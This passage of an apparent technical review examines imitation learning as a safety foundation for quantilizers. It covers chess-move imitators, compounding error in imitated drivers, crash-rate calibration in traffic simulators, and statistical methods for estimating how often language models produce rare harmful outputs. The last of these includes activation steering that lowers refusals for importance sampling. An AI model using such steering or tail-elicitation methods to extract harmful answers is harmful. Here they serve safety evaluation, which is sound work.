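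For example, suppose ten players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, different for each player. A perfect imitator of the group gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 6%. If it samples from these probabilities, it does as well as the average player, but if it always takes the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

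Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player in its data, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. A low temperature removes many of a real imitator's own errors as well as the players' mistakes, but removing its own errors could at most make it as good as a perfect imitator. The hundreds of extra rating points must therefore come mainly from canceling the players' mistakes. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if low-rated players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder.

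Mistakes that most players share don't cancel out, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is why the third model didn't improve. On their account, a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the higher-rated datasets. They also stress that canceling errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

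Calling the selected moves human behavior would be misleading. In the example, people make each move 40% of the time, but a person would find the best move on 40 turns in a row only about once in 10¹⁶ games, while the agent does so in every game. Always making the most common choice can also be harmful. If people skip each of five independent safety checks 60% of the time, they skip all five about 8% of the time, while an agent that always takes the most probable action skips all five every time.

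### How well do current models predict human moves?

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published result for predicting ordinary players' moves. On 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, the most probable move from its model, Maia-3, matched the player's move 57.1% of the time. An earlier model, Allie, reached 55.9% using search, and Maia-2 reached 52.0%. No model could reach 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

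The test left out the first ten moves of each game and every position after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds. Players under time pressure are harder to predict and probably blunder more, so the score omits many of the positions where unusual moves are most likely. Accuracy also depends only on the move a model rates most probable, so two models could have the same accuracy even if one gives a particular blunder a probability of one in a hundred and the other gives it one in a million.

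*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) examined the less probable moves of very strong players. The move played was among Maia-3's top 16 in 99.9% of positions for players rated 2500 to 2800 and in 99.7% for those above 3000. This is good coverage, since an average chess position has about 30 legal moves, but it misses one to three of every thousand moves played. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could draw all of its actions from a tail of that size.

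Maia-3's predictions become less reliable for these players. Carlson's system, Matilda, adjusts the probabilities of the 16 moves using a chess engine's evaluations. This reduced the average loss by 21.9% for players rated above 3000, but by less than 1% for players below 2800. In a smaller experiment that isolated the engine's contribution, the gain was 41% in positions where the move Maia-3 gave the highest probability was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. Where the player deviated, the engine's evaluations made the predictions worse. The average loss can therefore fall even when predictions of unexpected moves get worse.

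Carlson also found that, before filtering, 76% to 98% of the supposedly human data for ratings above 3000 came from accounts that were openly run by engines or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its terms of service. An imitator trained on that data would learn mostly from machines, and testing it on the same data wouldn't reveal the error.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate the weakest players but finds the best move when set to a higher rating. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activations detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer to choose the best move, which raised its accuracy on new positions of this kind from 14.4% to 82.8%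 for settings below 1200.

Maia-2 already found the best move in these positions at a higher skill setting, so the retraining recovered an existing ability. An imitator of weak players can thus make their mistakes while having information that would let it avoid them, and it may stop resembling them if someone trains it for anything else.

Some differences show up only when researchers look for a specific human habit. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia shares most of the human biases it examined, including a preference for captures and checks, but not the tendency to overlook backward moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) instead compares whole distributions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, to compare how a player and a model change the board. But rare errors barely change this measure. If a model gives a probability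 of 10⁻⁵ to something a player never does, that adds only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the divergence.

### What games leave out

The worst outcome of a chess game is a loss. A losing move with a probability of one in a billion raises the chance of losing by at most one in a billion, so errors about such moves hardly matter. In the example of the disastrous plan, errors about rare actions account for nearly all the risk. The result of a game is also usually the real goal, so the utility function leaves nothing important out. Carey's tasks are deliberate exceptions to this.

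A limit on losses also weakens the case for using a quantilizer. Carey proves that if the designer's omissions can do at most a known amount of harm but might bring unlimited benefits, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization. The maximizer's true performance falls short of the utility it achieves by at most that amount.

Finally, the rules of a game block many spurious actions. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained sometimes produced illegal moves, which the testing program rejected. After five failed attempts, the model lost the game. An agent acting in the real world has no complete list of legal moves to check its plans against.

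## Imitated drivers: accumulating error and crash rates

A driver makes thousands of small decisions on a single trip, and each one changes what the driver sees next. If an imitator steers slightly wrong, it soon has to act in a situation its training data doesn't contain.

Researchers have known about this since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simpler version in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a linear formula learned to turn each screen image into a steering angle. The formula predicted the person's steering well, even on images it hadn't seen in training. But when the formula steered, the kart fell off the track three or four times per lap, and more recordings didn't help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning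 and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the recorded laps were so similar that they contained little about how to recover from a mistake.

### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a trip consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average rate at which the imitator disagrees with the human in situations the human reaches. If a mistake had no effect on later decisions, the imitator would make about Tε mistakes per trip. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost can instead grow with the square of T.

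Until the imitator first disagrees with the human, both are in the same situations, so the error rate ε applies. The chance of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the chances for the separate decisions, which is Tε. After that, the imitator may be in unfamiliar situations and could get every remaining decision wrong, at a cost of at most T. So

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

The extra cost can get this high. Since ε is an average over the trip, all the error could fall on the first decision, which would then go wrong with probability Tε. If the car never recovers, the expected cost is T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyzes the case where the errors are spread evenly. The first mistake then comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the T − t + 1 decisions from t onward. Summing the expected cost over all t gives about T²ε/2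 when Tε is small.

For example, a lane-keeping system that steers five times a second makes 3,000 decisions in ten minutes. If it disagrees with a human driver once in 100,000 decisions and never gets back into its lane after a mistake, about 3% of ten-minute trips go wrong, and the average across all trips is 45 bad decisions. On a 20-minute trip, the average rises to about 176, nearly four times as many. If each mistake affected only one decision, the average for a ten-minute trip would be 0.03.

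### Asking the human about the imitator's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train an imitator on recorded human driving.
2. Let the imitator drive.
3. Have the human give the steering angle they would have chosen in each situation the imitator reached. The car doesn't carry out these corrections.
4. Add the corrections to the data, train a new imitator on everything collected so far, and repeat.

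If the imitator drifts to the edge of the road, the next round's data includes how a person would steer back. In Super Tux Kart, with about one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. In another test, an imitator learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. An imitator trained by ordinary behavioral cloning often got stuck against obstacles because the program had never been in that position, but one trained with DAgger learned to get free.

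The guarantee for DAgger depends on how well a human could recover from the imitator's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterward. Now let ε be the rate of disagreement in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. Then

extra cost ≤ uTε.

To see why, suppose the imitator makes the first t decisions and the human makes the rest. Giving the imitator one more decision changes the expected cost only if the two disagree on that decision, and by at most u if they do. Going from t = 0 to t = T one decision at a time therefore adds at most u times the sum of the disagreement rates, or uTε.

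If a person needs two seconds to return to the middle of the lane, u is 10 decisions. At an error rate of one in 100,000, the bound for a 3,000-decision trip is 0.3 bad decisions, compared with 90 from T²ε. But if a single wrong decision sends the car over a cliff, u is about T and the bound is T²ε again, so DAgger loses its advantage for the mistakes that matter most for safety.

The linear bound also requires that some imitator of the chosen kind can fit all the collected corrections with a small error. Even then, the guarantee covers only the best imitator from any round, not necessarily the last. Bagnell reports that a drone trained with DAgger flew through dense forest almost as well as its human pilot. Most of its failures happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The drone's controller had no memory, so corrections alone couldn't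 teach it to remember the first tree.

### When longer trips do no extra harm

The bound T²ε treats the error rate as fixed, but longer recordings also contain more data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore ask how the extra cost depends on the number of recorded trips, n. Suppose the human always does the same thing in the same situation, and training picks one of N candidate policies by maximizing the log probability of the recorded actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

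extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ)/n,

where R is the most that a whole trip can cost. The length of the trip doesn't appear. If the only cost is a crash that ends the trip, R stays the same for longer trips, and so does the bound. If every decision can cost up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly.

This works because the log probabilities of a trip's decisions add up to the log probability of the whole trip. Training therefore fits whole trips, and a candidate that makes a mistake somewhere on most trips soon looks implausible. The proof also uses the fact that the imitator and the human are in the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so one can measure it on human trips.

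This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. If the chance of any disagreement on a trip stays at 3% as trips get longer, the error rate per decision, ε, must be falling as 1/T, so T²ε grows only linearly. Foster and colleagues show that training achieves this when one of the candidate policies matches the human exactly and the number of candidates doesn't grow with T. The second condition is reasonable if the same network makes every decision, but fails if a separate policy is trained for each step of the trip. In that case, asking the human for corrections can still help.

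In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator didn't fall further short of the expert as the task got longer, once the rewards were scaled to be comparable.

The results are weaker when people's actions vary randomly in the same situation, and a quantilizer needs that variation to have a range of human actions to choose from. The error then shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trips. If each of the T decisions in a trip can increase the total loss by as much as 1, the number of recorded trips needed can grow as T². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that asks the human for corrections.

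Their guarantee is also too weak to rule out rare disasters. It limits the squared Hellinger distance D², the sum of (√m − √h)² over all possible trips, to 2 log(N/δ)/n. So for any one kind of trip, √m is at most √h + D. If people cause some disaster on one trip in a billion and D² is 10⁻⁵, the imitator could cause it on about one trip in 100,000. To limit the likelihood ratio to 4, D² would have to be 10⁻⁹. Even with only a million candidates and 99% confidence, that would take about 37 billion recorded trips.

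### Steering angles are not words

An imitator choosing among words or chess moves can often match the human exactly, but a steering angle is continuous. If the human turns the wheel 12 degrees and the imitator turns it 12.001, that counts as a disagreement, so ε is 1 at practically every decision and the bounds above are useless. For driving, the error has to be the distance between the two actions instead.

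Small deviations can grow quickly. If the imitator's steering makes any deviation from the human's path 5% larger at each decision, a deviation of 0.1 millimeters becomes 1.7 meters after 200 decisions, which take 40 seconds. If deviations instead shrank by 5% at each decision, the car would stay within 2 millimeters of the human's path even if every decision added a new error of 0.1 millimeters.

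Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that if an imitator is predictable and responds smoothly to changes in its situation, its error while driving can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This can happen even when the expert is also smooth and predictable, and small disturbances die out by themselves, both with no steering and with the expert in control.

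The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system is real. An imitator that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't be copying the expert. Any smooth imitator that copies the expert closely must destabilize one of the two.

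In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better. Action chunking, which means carrying out four or eight planned actions before observing the system again, helped further. But applying no control beat every learned policy in the long run, because errors didn't grow without control.

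The theorem doesn't apply to action chunking, because the imitator reacts to its own errors less often. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, since changing the learning algorithm alone can't remove the exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without the expert's control, no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid this growth.

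Another approach is to round each steering action to one of a limited number of values. The imitator can then learn a probability for each value, as a language model does for words. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyzes imitators that round their actions this way. (Quantization in this sense is unrelated to quantilizers.) However, the rounding introduces an error that more data doesn't remove.

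If disturbances die out quickly and the policies are smooth, this rounding error reduces performance by at most an amount proportional to T² times its size. A policy is smooth if it gives almost the same action probabilities in similar situations, so an imitator that has drifted slightly still acts much as it would have on the human's path. Rounding to evenly spaced values usually preserves enough smoothness for these results, but rounding schemes that a network learns from data may not. Cao and Xie construct a case where a learned scheme has a tiny average error on the expert's trips, but the imitator does badly at a constant fraction of decisions when it drives, even with unlimited data.

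Having the imitator plan its whole trip in a learned simulation, then carry out the actions without new observations, also reduces the growth in error from T² to T. This keeps the imitator's inputs close to the human data. The method relies on disturbances dying out by themselves, which is a poor assumption in traffic.

The table compares the results.

| Source | Main assumptions | Growth of the extra cost with trip length |
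|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate on the human's situations | Up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues | Fixed error rate on the imitator's situations, and a human could recover at a limited cost | T |
| Foster and colleagues | Predictable human, exact match among the candidates, one network for all steps | None if the total cost is limited, otherwise T |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, smooth and predictable imitator | Exponential in the worst case |
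| Cao and Xie | Rounded actions, disturbances die out, smooth policies | Up to T² for the rounding error |

The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, yet its errors didn't grow exponentially. This is consistent with the exponential result, which shows only that errors grow that fast in some systems. But a designer who has only recordings may be unable to tell whether their system is one of them.

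### Normal traffic, too many crashes

Human drivers average about one crash per million miles, according to *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023). At 30 miles per hour and five decisions a second, that is one crash in 600 million decisions. Suppose an imitator drives exactly like people, except that once in 10 million decisions it makes a mistake that causes a crash. It would crash about 61 times as often as people do, yet its speeds and following distances would look normal. The mistake adds only 10⁻⁷ nats per decision to its training loss, so over 17,000 miles of recordings its total loss would be just 1 nat higher than the correct model's.

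Developers of self-driving cars need realistic simulated traffic for testing, so they have good reason to compare simulated crash rates with real ones. Yan and colleagues made this comparison for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which had the fourth-highest crash rate in the state. Roadside sensors tracked every vehicle. They trained a neural network to predict, every 0.4 seconds, where each vehicle would go next from the last two seconds of traffic. They also used adversarial training, with a second network as the distinguisher.

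The network reproduced normal driving well but crashed unrealistically often. Yan and colleagues blame the small number of dangerous situations in the data and note that other imitation-based simulators also crash too much. They therefore added a check before each move. If the predicted positions of two vehicles overlap, the simulator lets the crash happen with a certain probability. Otherwise, another network, trained on simple physical rules, moves the vehicles apart.

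They set that probability by trial and error, multiplying it after each run by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one. For example, if allowing 10% of the predicted crashes gave five times the real crash rate, they would try 2% next. They then adjusted the probabilities separately for rear-end crashes, sideswipes and crashes at an angle.

In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, the final version had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues fitted the simulator to the real rate, so this agreement doesn't show that the network learned how often people crash. The near misses and crash severity are better evidence, because they came close to the real figures without being fitted directly. Yan and colleagues report that the network that pushes vehicles apart reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

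The real crash rate is estimated from 14 crashes over about 75 days, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.0 per 10,000 kilometers. Police recorded 520 crashes at the roundabout from 2016 to 2020, and none caused a serious or fatal injury, so the data can't show whether the simulator would produce fatal crashes at the right rate.

Newer work still finds that imitated drivers crash too often. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares eight driver models on a simulated three-lane highway. Three of them, neural networks fitted to real driving, crashed and left the road considerably more often than three traditional models that follow simple rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The rule-based models also looked more like real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part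 I* (2026) again relies on calibration, adjusting how often simulated drivers make particular kinds of errors until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. It assumes that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes.

Imitators can also crash too rarely. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) simulates human drivers and self-driving cars, the latter using data from the robotaxi company Waymo. When the random variation in driving followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, the simulations consistently had too few crashes. With a shifted power law, which makes large deviations much more common, the crash rates of both groups were consistent with real data without calibration to crashes. The simulated self-driving cars also crashed significantly less often than the simulated human drivers, as in reality.

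The choice of distribution matters so much because crashes come from extreme behavior. Under a bell curve, a deviation of more than six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than three. If the probability instead fell with the fourth power of the deviation, the larger deviation would be only 16 times rarer. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few such extremes, so both curves may fit the recordings about equally well.

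An imitator that takes dangerous actions less often than human drivers do does no harm when the quantilizer uses it only to choose its own actions. But if the quantilizer also uses the imitator to predict other drivers, it may rank a risky maneuver highly because the imitator predicts that everyone else will drive safely.

### What drift does to the cost bound

A quantilizer that drives could treat a whole trip as one action. If it ranks trips by how quickly they reach the destination, some of the fastest will involve failing to yield or cutting across the grass. Its safety guarantee then depends on how likely the imitator is to produce each whole trip, relative to human drivers, but recordings mostly show how the two compare in ordinary situations.

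Suppose people in the lane-keeping example also sometimes drift toward the edge of the road, but almost always steer back. The imitator has seen few such recoveries, so it steers back only half the time. The table gives invented figures for trips of 3,000 decisions.

| Event | People | Imitator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers toward the edge, per decision | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
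| Reaches the edge, per trip | 0.3% | 3% | 10 |
| Fails to steer back from the edge | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |
| Leaves the road, per trip | 3 in 10 million | 1.5% | 50,000 |

If trips across the grass rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 leaves the road every time, because it draws only from the top 1% of the imitator's trips and 1.5% of those trips cross the grass. Someone with 300 recorded trips could miss this, since the set would contain about one visit to the edge, and possibly none. If they measured the ratio only in the middle of the lane, they would find it to be at most 10 and might conclude that the quantilizer leaves the road on at most 0.03% of trips.

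If the likelihood-ratio condition holds in every situation people could ever reach, however rarely, the imitator can never get into a situation that is impossible for people, although the ratios still multiply over the trip. But a measurement covers only the situations in the sample. Outside the sample, the imitator's probabilities are guesses, and so is any estimate of the ratio.

The guarantee based on total variation distance has the same problem. If ε is the average distance per decision on human trips, the distance between whole trips can be as large as Tε, which adds up to TεC/q to the cost bound, where C is the most that a trip can cost. With T = 3,000, ε = 1/100,000 and q = 0.01, the added term can reach 3C. The bound is then higher than the maximum possible cost, so it guarantees nothing.

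Corrections from people would help, but DAgger collects them in situations that the imitator reaches by itself. A quantilizer selects unusual trips, so it is more often in situations that are rare even for the imitator. The designer would have to let the quantilizer choose trips, ask people what they would have done on them, and retrain the imitator, then repeat the process whenever q or the utility function changed. Even after many rounds, a low average rate of disagreement wouldn't bound the largest ratio.

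Calibrating the imitator to real outcomes could correct it more directly, by making trips that end in a crash as rare as they are among people. This worked at the roundabout because a computer can easily detect that two cars overlap, and because someone had counted the real crashes. But a quantilizer is supposed to limit harms that its designers never thought of, and designers can't calibrate an imitator to the human rate of a harm they don't know to look for.

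## Measuring how often a model does something rare

Yan and colleagues could correct their simulated drivers because they had data on real crashes. For a disastrous plan that people would choose once in a billion occasions, there are usually no recorded cases. Checking an imitator's probability m against the human probability h for such a plan takes an enormous number of observations, and for some plans no number is enough.

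### Counting human actions

If people take an action with probability h, the chance of not seeing it in n independent observations is (1 − h)ⁿ, or about e^(−hn). This drops to 5% when hn is about 3. So if the action never appears in n observations, we can be 95% confident that h is at most 3/n.

To support a limit of 10⁻⁹, a designer therefore needs about three billion observations with no instances. If a million people each supplied ten decisions a day, collecting them would take 300 days. But 3,000 decisions by one person are less informative than one decision each by 3,000 people. Every decision also has to fit the description of the situation that defines h.

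The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of all the actions not yet seen. If N₁ actions occur exactly once in N observations, that probability is about N₁/N. This is because an observation picked at random has probability N₁/N of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. If 600 of 10,000 recorded plans occur only once, about 6% of future plans will be ones that aren't in the records.

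For text, this share is large. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) applied the estimate to a collection of web pages and found that even after more than 10 million sequences of three or more words, the next one had a substantial chance of being new. With whole plans, nearly every record would be unique, so N₁/N would be close to 100%. A plan's absence from the records is then almost no evidence of whether people would choose it. The estimate also gives only a total, so an imitator could assign the right total probability to unseen plans but put all of it on the wrong ones.

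### Why the ratio is out of reach

To show that m(a)/h(a) is at most R, a designer needs an upper limit on m(a) and a lower limit on h(a). The table gives separately calculated 95% limits on h(a) from a billion human observations. It also gives the largest ratio those limits allow if the imitator takes the action with probability 10⁻⁸.

| Instances observed | Lower limit on h | Upper limit on h | Largest possible m/h |
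|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | unlimited |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 200 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 |

As long as the action never appears, more observations lower the upper limit on its probability but leave the lower limit at zero. We therefore can't use records to verify the likelihood-ratio condition for the actions that matter most, the ones people never take.

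The designer can instead limit m directly. Let A be a set of actions defined in advance as catastrophic, and m(A) the imitator's total probability for them. A quantilizer takes an action in A with probability at most m(A)/q. For q = 10⁻³ and at most one catastrophe in a million tasks, m(A) must be at most 10⁻⁹. If no action costs more than C, no action outside A costs more than a smaller amount C′, and ε is the total variation distance between h and m, then

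expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × (expected cost of the humans + εC′ + m(A)C).

A limit on m(A) is easier to check, because a tester can run the imitator as often as the computing budget allows and read the probability of every word it produces. But unlike the original cost bound, this limit covers only the harms in A.

### Errors on rare sentences in a known language

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues created an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output, sampled at a temperature of 0.85, as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this output. For 500,000 further sentences, they compared log m(x) with log h(x), where m(x) is the probability a new model gives sentence x and h(x) is its true probability in the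 artificial language.

The new models gave most sentences too low a probability. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average of log(h/m) over sentences from the language is KL(h‖m), which can't be negative. The more informative findings are that the underestimates were worse for rarer sentences and that extra data didn't remove them. With 30 million training sentences, the underestimates shrank at first and then leveled off.

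The models' perplexities give a rough idea of the size of the error. GPT-2 Medium had a perplexity of 25.4 after training on a million sentences and 21.6 after 30 million. With the smaller dataset, its loss was therefore at least about 0.16 nats per token above the minimum. At that rate, the model would give a 20-token sentence about 1/26 of its true probability. Longer sentences had larger errors than the average error per token would predict.

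After about five passes through the training data, GPT-2 Medium gave the training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities, however rare they were, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. A test on the training data would therefore have missed this error.

To find which strings had received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to each sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. As the number of changes grew, the model went from underestimating the probability of the altered sentences to overestimating it. It also overestimated the probability of strings of random tokens. The likelihood-ratio condition forbids such overestimates, but most of these strings would be gibberish, which a utility function would probably rank low. Fluent, sensible-looking sentences that would almost never occur in the language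 are a greater danger for a quantilizer, but the experiment didn't cover them.

Real human text may well be harder to imitate, because the artificial language came from the same kind of network as most of the models that learned it. The errors were also larger when the language was more predictable.

### Estimating a probability without waiting for the event

Sampling the imitator until something rare happens is slow. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion samples.

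Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested faster methods on three small language models. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, given random inputs of one of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

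Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input a million times as likely, each success with that input counts as only a millionth of a success. The average is right in the long run, provided that the new distribution can produce every input that leads to the target. The methods differ in how they choose the new distribution:

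- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It favors tokens that, according to the network's gradients, would raise the target's score.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs where the target scores highly. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together.

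The other two use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any input that produces the target:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the network's final internal activations, a list of numbers for each input. It splits each list into a component along one direction that is important for the target, and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The result is right only if the components and remainders are independent.
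- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates how often the gap would close.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
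| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| MHIS | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still off by a factor of 5, which is only moderately better than the factor of 14 from a constant guess. These figures also overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't know those probabilities in practice. They also report that the searches often find no suitable input for the rarest targets and return an estimate of zero, while QLD tends to overestimate.

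Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into a series of common ones. Their method starts with a sample of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, creates variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If half survive each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally, the method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. QLD could do better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily. A designer who needs an upper limit on m would prefer overestimates, but a method that usually overestimates doesn't guarantee a limit.

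A failed search is also weak evidence that an event is impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

### Random answers to a fixed request

Wu and Hilton varied the inputs and always took the model's most likely output. A quantilizer picks its output at random for a given input, so its designers need to know the probability of a harmful output for that input.

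Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

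To avoid drawing so many answers, they used importance sampling with an altered copy of the model. They added a fixed vector to the copy's internal activations, which made it refuse less often. They then weighted each of the copy's answers by the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the copy's. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

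Yang and colleagues measured much rarer events by training a copy of the model. Training raises a score that tends to increase with the event's probability, such as the probability of an important word, and penalizes the copy's KL divergence from the original model. Without the penalty, the copy tends to concentrate on a few ways of producing the event.

They tested the method mainly on events of the form "this token appears somewhere in the output", because the true probability of such an event is easier to estimate. One can run the original model normally and add up the probabilities it gives the token at each step until the token appears. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. The tests used outputs of up to 50 tokens, from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. For probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient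 as direct sampling, counting the work of training the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth.

Importance sampling can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose a model can reach a catastrophe by one route with probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and by another with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the copy almost always takes the second route, repeated estimates will cluster around 10⁻¹⁰, about a tenth of the true value. Only a very rare sample from the first route, with an enormous weight, would reveal the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe can't rule out routes that the copy rarely takes.

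Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using an altered copy. They periodically shift sampling effort toward partial outputs for which the model's internal activations suggest the event is becoming more likely. This could still miss a path to the event whose early steps look harmless.

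### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A model in wide use receives far more requests than its developers can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore tries to predict from a small sample how likely the worst request in a large deployment is to produce some unwanted behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues measure each sampled request's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behavior. They take the ten highest values, convert each to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score higher. They then extend the line to forecast the highest p in the deployment.

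On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the forecast for −log p is 12 for the worst of 100 requests (a probability of about 6 in a million) and 9 for the worst of 1,000 (about 1 in 8,000). The factor is then 0.75, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is 9 × 0.75² ≈ 5.1, a probability of about 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases.

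Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Calculating that probability takes a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other wording. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to billions of requests, but that relies on ten data points representing the whole tail. If one request in ten million is of a kind the sample doesn't contain, those ten points wouldn't show it. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones.

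### What a pass would certify

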